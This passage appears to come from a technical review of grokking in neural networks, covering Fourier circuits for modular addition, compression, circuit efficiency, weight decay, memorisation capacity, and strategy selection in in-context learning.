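| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

At frequency 1 alone, the answers 1 and 3 score not far below the correct answer, 2. The other frequencies also peak at 2 but differ everywhere else, so adding them widens the gap. Modulo 7 has only these three distinct frequencies, because frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as 3, 2 and 1.

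Modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not have been enough in practice. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113 of a turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both of these frequencies but below zero at frequency 52.

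McCracken and colleagues, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a few random frequencies are enough for modular addition. By their formula, four frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer scores higher than every other by 0.4 or more. Doubling the modulus quadruples the size of the table but adds less than one to the number of frequencies needed for the same chance. In the networks they trained on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding. Those learn every available frequency, and the researchers do not know why.

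### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding across the 113 inputs. Only six frequencies had any noticeable strength, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. Of the 512 units in the hidden layer, 433 closely followed a single frequency. The weights from this layer to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five waves in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the scores.

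Such patterns could be a by-product of some other computation, so Nanda and colleagues also edited the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the five lowered it by 70%. Blocking the ten patterns between the hidden layer and the scores raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. This is much stronger evidence than the Fourier analysis alone, because it shows that the network needs these waves and not the rest.

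Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this difference to competition between frequencies within each hidden unit of a two-layer network. Which frequency wins depends on how strong each one is at the start and how well its waves line up. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also found the Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another. Editing the weights confirmed that the network's accuracy depends on the algorithm's frequencies.

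Specifying five frequencies out of 56 takes at most 29 bits. The algorithm therefore has a short description, although the weights that implement it take up millions of bits.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they looked for them earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the circuit for addition improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It is low if the network has memorised the pairs and high if it relies on the circuit for them.

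| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | falls suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually came to depend on the waves, even for pairs it had already memorised, while it still got every training pair right and did badly on the others. Keeping only the five frequencies made its answers to unseen pairs more accurate before the full network improved, so the remains of the memorised solution were apparently interfering with a circuit that already worked. Test loss dropped suddenly when those remains disappeared, but the network had built the circuit over thousands of earlier passes.

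The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. The network did not generalise without weight decay or another form of regularisation, although Power and colleagues' division network eventually did.

The two measures cannot predict when a network will grok, because they require the network's final frequencies, which differ from run to run. All five networks had finished memorising after about 1,400 passes, but the later phases came at different times.

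### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "clock" to the algorithm above and described another, the "pizza". The pizza algorithm places the numbers on circles in the same way, but then takes the midpoint between the points for a and b instead of adding their angles.

Modulo 7, the pairs (1, 1), (0, 2), (4, 5) and (3, 6) add up to 2. At frequency 1, their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, the first two on one side of the centre and the last two on the other. Every answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. The network finds the answer by identifying the slice that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, each of which a pair of ReLU units can compute. The clock algorithm, by contrast, has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention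 makes possible.

The weakness of the pizza is that some midpoints lie close to the centre, where the slices meet. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For (1, 1) it is 1, but for (3, 6) it is only 0.22, so the right answer has a much smaller lead. A second frequency also helps here, because at frequency 2 the midpoint for (3, 6) is 0.90 from the centre.

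Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59. In one network, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally. This network's scores depended on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula 75%. A network with ordinary attention showed no such pattern. Networks in between switched from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

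McCracken and colleagues regard both algorithms as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Each frequency gives an approximate remainder. Frequency 14, for instance, barely distinguishes between answers that are 8 apart modulo 113, so it roughly gives the remainder after division by 8. The network combines several of these approximate remainders to find the one answer consistent with all of them.

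In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that networks learn the clock at all. They studied the inputs to the first hidden layer in hundreds of trained networks. With both fixed and ordinary attention, these inputs depended almost entirely on the sum of the two points, as in the pizza. The same was true of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two numbers per pair captured over 99% of the variation. A network that received the embeddings of a and b side by side, instead of added together, kept the two points separate and needed four numbers.

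The result for the published clock network is hard to reconcile with two distinct algorithms, at least in the first hidden layer. Zhong and colleagues measured a clear difference in how strongly the final scores depend on a − b, but this could be a difference of degree. The two sides disagree about how a network combines the two points, but they agree that it places numbers on circles at a few frequencies and that its scores peak at a + b, so either way it has learned a rule.

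### Compressed size during training

A network's weights take up the same number of bits before and after it groks. Ordinary file compression does not shrink them much, because most of those bits are random leftovers from the starting weights and the training process. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) therefore simplified each network before compressing it. They replaced its weight matrices with lower-rank approximations wherever this saved space, and rounded the numbers. They then searched for the amount of simplification that gave the smallest compressed file without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount. The size of that file, 30 to 40 times smaller than with plain compression, is an upper limit on how many bits the network needs to perform about as well.

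In one study, transformers were trained on 20 or 30% of the tables for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks with regularisation, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Without regularisation, the compressed size also rose during memorisation, but it stayed high and the networks never generalised. The rise and fall is what one would expect if a network first stores thousands of answers and later replaces them with a short rule.

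The result depends on a good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, the rise and fall did not appear in the addition and subtraction networks trained with ordinary weight decay. With plain compression, the size hardly varied. Even their smallest files were too large to give a useful bound on the error, so they were still far longer than the shortest program for the task.

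Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, tracked several measures in a 48-layer transformer trained on the same four operations modulo 97. To find which attention heads mattered, they copied a head's output from one calculation into another and measured how far the answer shifted. After 1,000 steps, influential heads were scattered across all layers. After 100,000 steps, they were mainly in the first 16 and last 16 layers, and skipping the heads in the middle layers had almost no effect on accuracy. Over the same period, the embeddings formed a ring and their strength became concentrated in a few frequencies.

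The third measure estimates Kolmogorov complexity. Zhang, Shen and colleagues sorted each layer's weights by size into four equal groups, divided the resulting grid into small blocks, and gave low scores to blocks that short random programs often produce. Shrinking all the weights by the same proportion leaves the groups unchanged, so weight decay cannot lower the score that way. The total score still fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports that its estimate of complexity also falls as networks with up to a billion weights learn to generalise, and rises when they overfit.

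### Does compression cause grokking?

Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that simplification drives grokking, and DeMoss and colleagues suggest that it is the central mechanism. But the network's complexity would also fall if simplification were only a result of generalising, because a network that has learned a short rule no longer needs its stored answers.

The timing suggests that simplicity is a consequence of generalisation, at least when simplicity means low rank. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked the rank of networks and found that compression began after test accuracy had started to rise in all 45 runs, so the fall in rank cannot have caused the rise. But Nanda and colleagues saw the sum of the squared weights fall for thousands of passes before the test loss did. Weight decay may therefore help to build the circuit, even if the drop in rank comes too late to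 do so.

Experiments that change a network's complexity directly are more informative than evidence from timing, but their results are also mixed. DeMoss and colleagues added a penalty on rank to the training loss, and their networks grokked and became more compressible than networks trained with weight decay alone. However, they also used weight decay and added random noise to the weights, so the penalty may not have caused the grokking. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, imposing a low rank did not make networks grok sooner. The comparison with unregularised networks has a similar weakness, because weight decay could make a network smaller and help it generalise through separate mechanisms.

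Some networks generalise without looking simple by every measure. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks without weight decay, using dropout instead, which switches off random hidden units during training. Several of these reached nearly perfect test accuracy, although their embeddings were spread over many frequencies instead of a few.

The measures can also disagree. The local learning coefficient describes how freely the weights can change without raising the loss, and a lower value means a simpler solution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that the coefficient closely tracks how far one can compress the Pythia family of language models, but *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found no relationship between the coefficient and compressibility in networks trained on modular addition.

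## What decides whether a network memorises or generalises

A network trained on modular addition can fit its data by storing the answers or by adding. In the two-part code, the amount of data determines which of these is shorter. A table of N answers, each with V possible values, takes N log₂ V bits. A rule takes a fixed number of bits, L, however many answers it produces, so it is shorter once

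N > L / log₂ V

Addition modulo 113 has 113 possible answers, so a 2,000-bit rule takes fewer bits than memorising the answers once there are more than about 293 examples, or 2.3% of the full table. The expression `(a+b)%113`, which takes 80 bits, is shorter from about 12 examples.

The crossover is also roughly where 2,000-bit rules stop fitting the examples by luck. At 293 examples, about one such rule unrelated to addition might still fit, but at 300 the expected number is about 2^−46. Rules that are nearly right are harder to exclude, and the Occam bound gives no useful limit on a 2,000-bit rule's error with fewer than about 1,400 examples.

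### The crossover in real networks

Real networks need more data than this. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned to add from 3,830 pairs. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, found that small transformers did not generalise from 25% or less of the tables for modular addition and subtraction. For a modulus of 107, 25% is about 2,860 pairs. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, took networks that had already learned to add modulo 113 and trained them further on only part of the table. With 800 to 1,000 pairs, some kept only about 70% accuracy on the unseen pairs.

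If a stored answer takes 6.8 bits, a crossover at 900 examples implies a rule of about 6,100 bits, and one at 2,860 examples implies a rule of over 19,000 bits. The lower figure is probably the better estimate, because some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with more training. A network that starts from random weights has to find the rule as well as store it, and finding it takes much longer when data are scarce.

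Even 6,100 bits is far more than a Python program needs, because Python has addition built in. A network has no instruction for computing a cosine, so it must store the values in its weights. The embedding alone needs a cosine and a sine for each of 113 numbers at each of five frequencies, which makes 1,130 values, or about 6,800 bits at six bits each. This comparison is rough, because gradient descent does not directly minimise the number of bits. The size of the weights and the speed of learning affect what a network learns more directly.

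### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by the size of the weights that different circuits need. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up its scores still lowers the loss, as in linear classifiers. Larger scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights.

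On this account, a network groks under three conditions:

- It can fit the training data with a circuit that generalises or with one that memorises.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

A simplified model shows how weight decay shifts a network from one circuit to the other. Let g be the score that the generalising circuit gives the right answer on a training example, and m the score from the memorising circuit. In one version of the model, the weight-decay penalty is proportional to

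g^(5/3) + 4m^(5/3)

so the memorising circuit costs four times as much for the same score. There are many ways to reach a total score of 9:

| Generalising circuit | Memorising circuit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 156 |
| 9 | 0 | 39 |
| 8 | 1 | 36 |

The last combination needs the smallest weights overall. On an unseen input, the memorising circuit adds its score to a wrong answer, but the right answer still scores higher, by 8 to 1. The exponent depends on how quickly the scores grow with the weights. If they grow faster than the square of the weights, as they do in ReLU networks with more than two layers and no bias terms, using only the efficient circuit needs the smallest weights.

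In simulations of this model, Varma and colleagues gave the generalising circuit much smaller starting weights so that it would grow slowly. The memorising circuit fitted the training data first. The generalising circuit began to grow substantially only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising one. There was no delay when both circuits started with equal weights, and the test loss never fell when the generalising circuit was the less efficient one. The simulations show that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking. They don't show that real networks meet those conditions, because the researchers built both circuits into the model.

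For real networks, the theory predicts that a memorising circuit needs larger weights to produce the same scores as the dataset grows, because each new example gives it one more answer to store. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its weights should not need to change. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some transformers on random labels, so that they could only memorise. They trained others on large parts of the addition table and kept those in which the waves of the Fourier algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the scores' strength.

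As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given score, while the norm needed by the generalising networks stayed flat. The theory therefore implies a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, meaning that they need the same weight norm for the same score. The two-part code has the same kind of crossover, measured in bits instead of weight norm. The norm needed also varied considerably between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

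### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Suppose a network has learned to add from the full addition table and then continues training on a small part of it. The rule still gets every training pair right, so there are no training errors to push the network away from it. But if the part is smaller than the critical size, a memorised table can produce the same scores with smaller weights, and weight decay should gradually replace the rule with memorisation. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they called ungrokking, and then observed it. On small enough parts, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy remained perfect.

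The theory also predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, since changing the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient. In the experiments, accuracy fell sharply at nearly the same dataset size for every strength tested, and the same was true for most of the other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks. Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because the prediction was unusual and came before the experiment. It also shows that a network can lose a rule it has already learned.

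Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and get only some unseen pairs right. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one that reached 83% accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. One, trained on 1,532 pairs, rose to about 55% after eight million passes through the data, stayed there for ten million more, then reached 100%.

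In these experiments, a network trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% with fewer than half as many. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

### Generalising without weight decay

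The biggest limitation of this account is that it relies on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why they often fail to do so. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In the common 32-bit number format, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves it at 1. With two possible answers, the right answer's probability therefore rounds to 1 once its score leads by about 16. The computed loss is then exactly zero and the gradient for that score vanishes, so learning largely stops.

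Networks without weight decay tend to reach this limit. Once they fit the training data, most of the gradient only scales up the scores. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Without weight decay, a network with two hidden layers learned addition modulo 113 from 40% of the pairs, while the norm of its weights rose substantially. With ordinary softmax, the network stayed at chance on unseen pairs. In another experiment, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales the scores, and networks generalised quickly without first overfitting.

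Singh and colleagues also report generalisation without weight decay and with a rising norm, and they argue that this refutes the efficiency account. Their evidence is weaker, because these networks learned to imitate the outputs of another network that had already grokked addition or subtraction with a different modulus. Those outputs carried information that the training answers lacked. With neither such a teacher nor weight decay, their networks did not grok within 15,000 iterations on 30% of the pairs.

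The experiments by Prieto and colleagues show that networks can generalise without weight decay or a shrinking norm. Efficiency, the ratio of scores to weight norm, could still explain why they generalise, because it can improve while the norm grows. This happens in the linear classifiers that Soudry and colleagues analysed, whose weights approach the maximum-margin direction as they grow. Their proof does not cover the modified softmax, because its loss lacks an exponential tail. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent adds to the effect of weight decay, which is plausible but still a conjecture for networks that learn modular addition.

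Penalties based on other measures of simplicity can also favour the rule. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), networks grokked when training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, or the sum of the weight matrices' singular values, instead of the squared weights. With the penalty on absolute weights, the sum of the squared weights rose even as the network generalised.

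Weight norm affects how long a network takes to generalise. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first trained networks with weight decay, without fixing the norm. For a given task and strength of weight decay, the networks generalised at almost the same norm, whatever the size of the training set. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The networks generalised at whatever norm they were held at, but raising that norm by 10% roughly doubled the time they took to do so. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon restored the usual norm.

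Large weights might slow learning because each step changes them by a smaller proportion. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that this relative step size, not the norm itself, is responsible, and shows that raising the learning rate at chosen moments can trigger grokking. But a 10% larger norm reduces the relative step by only about 10%, which seems too little to double the time. Truong and colleagues also found that, over the ranges they tested, changing the norm had about a 19-fold effect, while changing the learning rate had about a twofold effect.

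Too much weight decay can also prevent generalisation. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths on an arithmetic task modulo 97. No network generalised within the allotted training at 0.001 or 0.01. All of them did at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, and they took one-sixth as long at 1.0 as at 0.1. Only three of the ten generalised at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds in a simplified model that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, but that regularisation determines whether the model can reach a given level of test performance.

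### Capacity in bits per parameter

A network might also generalise because it has no room to memorise. Random labels make it possible to measure that room, since a network can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. If it gives the correct label a probability p, it has stored

log₂ V + log₂ p

bits about that example. With 113 possible labels, a uniform guess counts as zero bits, a probability of one half as 5.8 bits, and certainty as 6.8. Adding up these values over the dataset gives the total, which rises with the size of the dataset until the network can store no more. That maximum is the network's capacity.

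In *How much can language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, can hold about 675 megabytes. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers, perhaps partly because they trained with strong weight decay and dropout. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, per parameter, even with each weight rounded to eight bits. Capacity therefore depends on the training method and the kind of information as well as the number of weights.

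Morris and colleagues also trained language models on text datasets of increasing size. They distinguished the information a model stores about its particular training data, which they call unintended memorisation, from the information it stores about the process that generated the data. The models memorised until they reached capacity. With still more data, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. This makes sense, because a full model can lower its loss further only by using patterns that many examples share.

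Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, however. Even at 0.785 bits per weight, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained could store about 157,000 bits, six times what their training answers take up, yet they learned to add.

### Memorisation time and generalisation time

Circuit efficiency concerns which solution a network ends up with. Song and Ye studied which one it reaches first. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division, for the ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random starts for each combination of size and prime. For each combination they measured two times separately:

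- The generalisation time is the number of passes through the data before the network gets 99% of the unseen entries right.
- The memorisation time is the number of passes before an identical network fits 99% of a dataset of random labels that takes as many bits to store as the division answers.

A network trained on division may learn part of the rule while it memorises. Random labels have no rule to learn, so the second measurement captures only memorisation.

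Memorisation time depended mainly on the share of its capacity that a network would need to store the data. If f is that share, P the number of weights and p the prime, the measurements approximately followed

memorisation time = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

For division modulo 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which fit into a network of about 55,000 weights. With 100,000 weights, the data take up 55% of the capacity, and the formulas give about 15,000 passes to memorise and 270 to generalise. With 250,000 weights, the data take up only 22%, and both times are a little under 100 passes. Larger networks do both faster, but in this range memorisation speeds up much more. Grokking should begin near the size where the two times are equal, since a larger network can memorise before it generalises.

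Song and Ye defined the onset of grokking as the smallest network for which all ten runs fitted the training data before they generalised. Across the ten primes, the onset and the measured crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the onset network was typically 32% smaller than the crossing implied. The crossing predicted the onset better than capacity alone did. For addition and multiplication, the crossing put the five tested primes in the correct or nearly correct order, but grokking began at less than half the predicted size. The crossing therefore predicts how the onset changes with the prime better than it predicts the exact network size.

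The generalisation time and the onset both come from the same networks' accuracy on unseen entries, so the correlation is less independent than it looks. The delays were also often short. In Song and Ye's repeated runs near the onset, the shortest delay among the ten starts was usually one to five passes, far less than in the first grokking experiments. Their criterion identifies which solution comes first, even if the other follows almost immediately.

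Some networks were too small to grok but large enough to memorise. In the modulo 107 task, a network with about 137,000 weights had room for almost three times the training answers, yet at least one of its ten runs generalised without memorising first. In longer runs, networks took more than 10,000 passes to fit random labels that needed 49% of their capacity, and after 30,000 passes they had still not fitted labels that needed 56%. Because filling its capacity takes so long, a network can have enough room for a table and still learn the rule first.

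An experiment by Prieto and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate input, which made the pairs harder to memorise. Accuracy on training and unseen pairs then rose together, without weight decay. The task was still modular addition, so the delay depends on how easily a network can memorise the inputs as well as on the rule it has to learn.

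Weight decay also changes the generalisation time. In Song and Ye's networks for division modulo 113, this time was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay strength, so halving the strength lengthened it by about 40%. If the time depended only on how fast weight decay shrinks the weights, halving the strength should double it. Something else must therefore contribute to the speed, though Song and Ye's theoretical models do not fully explain it.

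### A limit near 168

A larger prime gives a larger table, which takes longer to memorise. In Song and Ye's formulas, the generalisation time falls slightly as the prime grows. Above an estimated limit of 167.89 (95% interval 149 to 193), memorisation should therefore never be faster than generalisation, whatever the size of the network.

Song and Ye had fitted the formulas only to primes up to 139, so larger primes provided a test. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. But they found five exceptions beyond the predicted limit of 168, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. Some individual runs also had a delay at the largest primes, including 30 of 190 runs at 199 and eight of ten runs for one network size at 197. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly for primes from 173 to 197, the curves still crossed, which the formulas had not predicted.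 The evidence suggests that grokking disappears gradually rather than at a sharp limit.

Reducing the training data should bring grokking back, because fewer entries take less time to memorise. Song and Ye tested this at 197 with five runs for each network size. When they trained on 40% of the table instead of half, delays returned in all five runs at about 760,000 weights. With 30% they began at about 210,000 weights, and with 25% at about 110,000.

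## How data and complexity select among several algorithms

In modular arithmetic, a memorised table and a rule can both fit the training data perfectly. In other tasks, the simple solution fits the data slightly worse than the complex one. Researchers study such cases through in-context learning, in which a transformer works out a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For instance, a language model can continue "chien: dog, chat: cat, cheval:" with "horse".

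A transformer could solve a task by recognising it from training and recalling how to do it, or by running a general procedure that works for any task of the same kind. For some simple tasks, the best possible version of each method has an exact formula, so researchers can check which formula a network's outputs match.

### Two predictors for linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a list w of eight random numbers. Each example pairs a random input x with an output y, which equals w·x plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer reads a sequence of up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each output from the examples before it. Training used a fixed set of M tasks but drew new inputs and noise for every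 sequence, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the individual answers.

The lowest possible training loss comes from comparing the examples with every training task and taking a weighted average:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²)

The sum in the exponent runs over the examples so far, so a task that fits them badly gets almost no weight. This memorising predictor has to store all M tasks.

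The best predictor for tasks in general is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula finds the w that minimises the squared error plus σ² times the squared norm of w. The formula stores no tasks, so its description stays the same length regardless of the number of tasks.

Suppose each task is just one slope, the training tasks have slopes −1 and 1, and every example has x = 1 and happens to contain no noise. The two predictors then estimate the slope as follows:

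| Examples | Training task, slope 1: memorising | Training task, slope 1: ridge | New task, slope 0.5: memorising | New task, slope 0.5: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The memorising predictor identifies a training task from a single example. On the new task, it settles on the nearest stored slope, and further examples only increase the probability it assigns to that wrong slope.

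### The task diversity threshold

The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, the transformers' outputs moved towards those of ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, they did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks and clearly better than the memorising predictor. Their loss on the training tasks was higher than the memorising predictor's would have been.

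Longer training on the same tasks favoured memorising, as one would expect, when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but from 32,768 tasks upwards it brought the transformers closer to ridge regression. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when training lasted four times as long.

Going from eight numbers per task to 32 raised the threshold only about fourfold, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. The training tasks therefore did not simply fill that space. The transformers also did better on new tasks than a memorising predictor whose stored tasks were blurred by the best possible amount, so blurred memories are not enough to explain the result.

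Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and making the small transformer wider or deeper raised it. Both effects make sense if how hard it is to store tasks depends on the network and its training.

### Predicting the strategy from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a formula and tested it in three settings:

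- **Regression:** the task above.
- **Urns:** each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball. The memorising predictor compares the draws with the urns from training. The general one counts the balls of each colour, adds one to each count, and divides by the new total.
- **Classification:** the network labels a noisy copy of an item. The memorising predictor recalls the item's label from training, while the general one copies the label of a similar item in the input.

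The formula gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the general predictor's. ΔK = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) is the memorising predictor's extra complexity, where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general predictors. The network's output should then be a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one. At η = 0 both count equally, and at η = 3 the memorising predictor has 95% of the weight.

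To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the Python code of each predictor, together with any tasks it had to store, using four compression programs, and took the size of the smallest file. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. They did this for 72 sets of 11 training runs, with network width, input length and task size varying between sets.

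The formula closely reproduced the transformers' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, an average rank correlation of 0.97 for urns, and an average agreement of 0.92 for classification. This is an impressive fit for three constants, though the constants differed for each set. The formula does not apply to the start of training, before the network resembles either predictor. In three classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the general predictor's file size by five, because transformers memorise a few items more easily than one would expect from the compressed code.

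The fitted value of the exponent β shows a similar limitation. Without β, the formula penalised complexity much more heavily than the transformers did. β also fell as the networks became wider, which means wider networks memorised more readily.

According to the formula, complexity matters most early in training, when N is small, so the general strategy comes first. The memorising predictor's lower loss counts for more as training goes on, and the two strategies are level at

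N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would quadruple this time. Adding tasks raises ΔK and shrinks ΔL, because the two predictors give similar answers when many tasks are stored. The switch should therefore come disproportionately later as the number of tasks grows, as it did in the urn experiments. With the largest numbers of tasks, the networks moved towards memorising even more slowly than predicted.

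Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning "non-Bayesian" because a Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the training tasks would use the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a Bayesian learner's prior can also favour simple strategies, and that such a learner would choose ridge regression until it had enough evidence against it.

### Strategies that appear and then vanish

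Several experiments have shown networks making this switch. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on the regression task. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised in the training tasks. This is the reverse of grokking. With 362 or more training tasks, the networks stayed with ridge regression until training ended.

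More than two strategies can compete. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used Markov chains, which generate sequences where the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it. Their transformers learned from 4 to 2,048 different chains with ten symbols each, and four algorithms accounted for the results:

| | Uses the training chains | Uses only the current sequence |
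|---|---|---|
| Counts single symbols | Finds chains with similar symbol frequencies | Predicts each symbol as often as it has appeared |
| Counts pairs of symbols | Finds chains with similar transitions | Estimates the transitions directly |

With 64 chains, the network first relied mainly on counts of single symbols in the current sequence, then on counts of pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it gradually switched to recalling the training chains. A weighted mixture of the four algorithms reproduced its outputs almost exactly. Park and colleagues chose the weights using only training chains, yet the mixture also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

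The amount a network had to store to memorise the chains also depended on the number of symbols in each chain. A chain has two free probabilities if it has two symbols and 90 if it has ten. With two symbols, the networks recalled the training chains even when there were 2,048 of them. With ten symbols, a network with four times the embedding width needed 16 times as many chains before it estimated transitions directly.

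Researchers disagree about whether there is a threshold number of tasks above which a network would never memorise them. Wurgaft and colleagues found that with 256 or 512 regression tasks, transformers moved closer to both the memorising predictor and ridge regression during training, but faster towards the memorising predictor. They present this as a refutation of the threshold. However, the transformers were still approaching ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues had reported, so any claim about a much longer run is an extrapolation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a real threshold for Markov chains. The time needed to memorise the chains appears to grow without limit as their number approaches a critical value, and a separate measure of memorisation gives a consistent estimate of that value.

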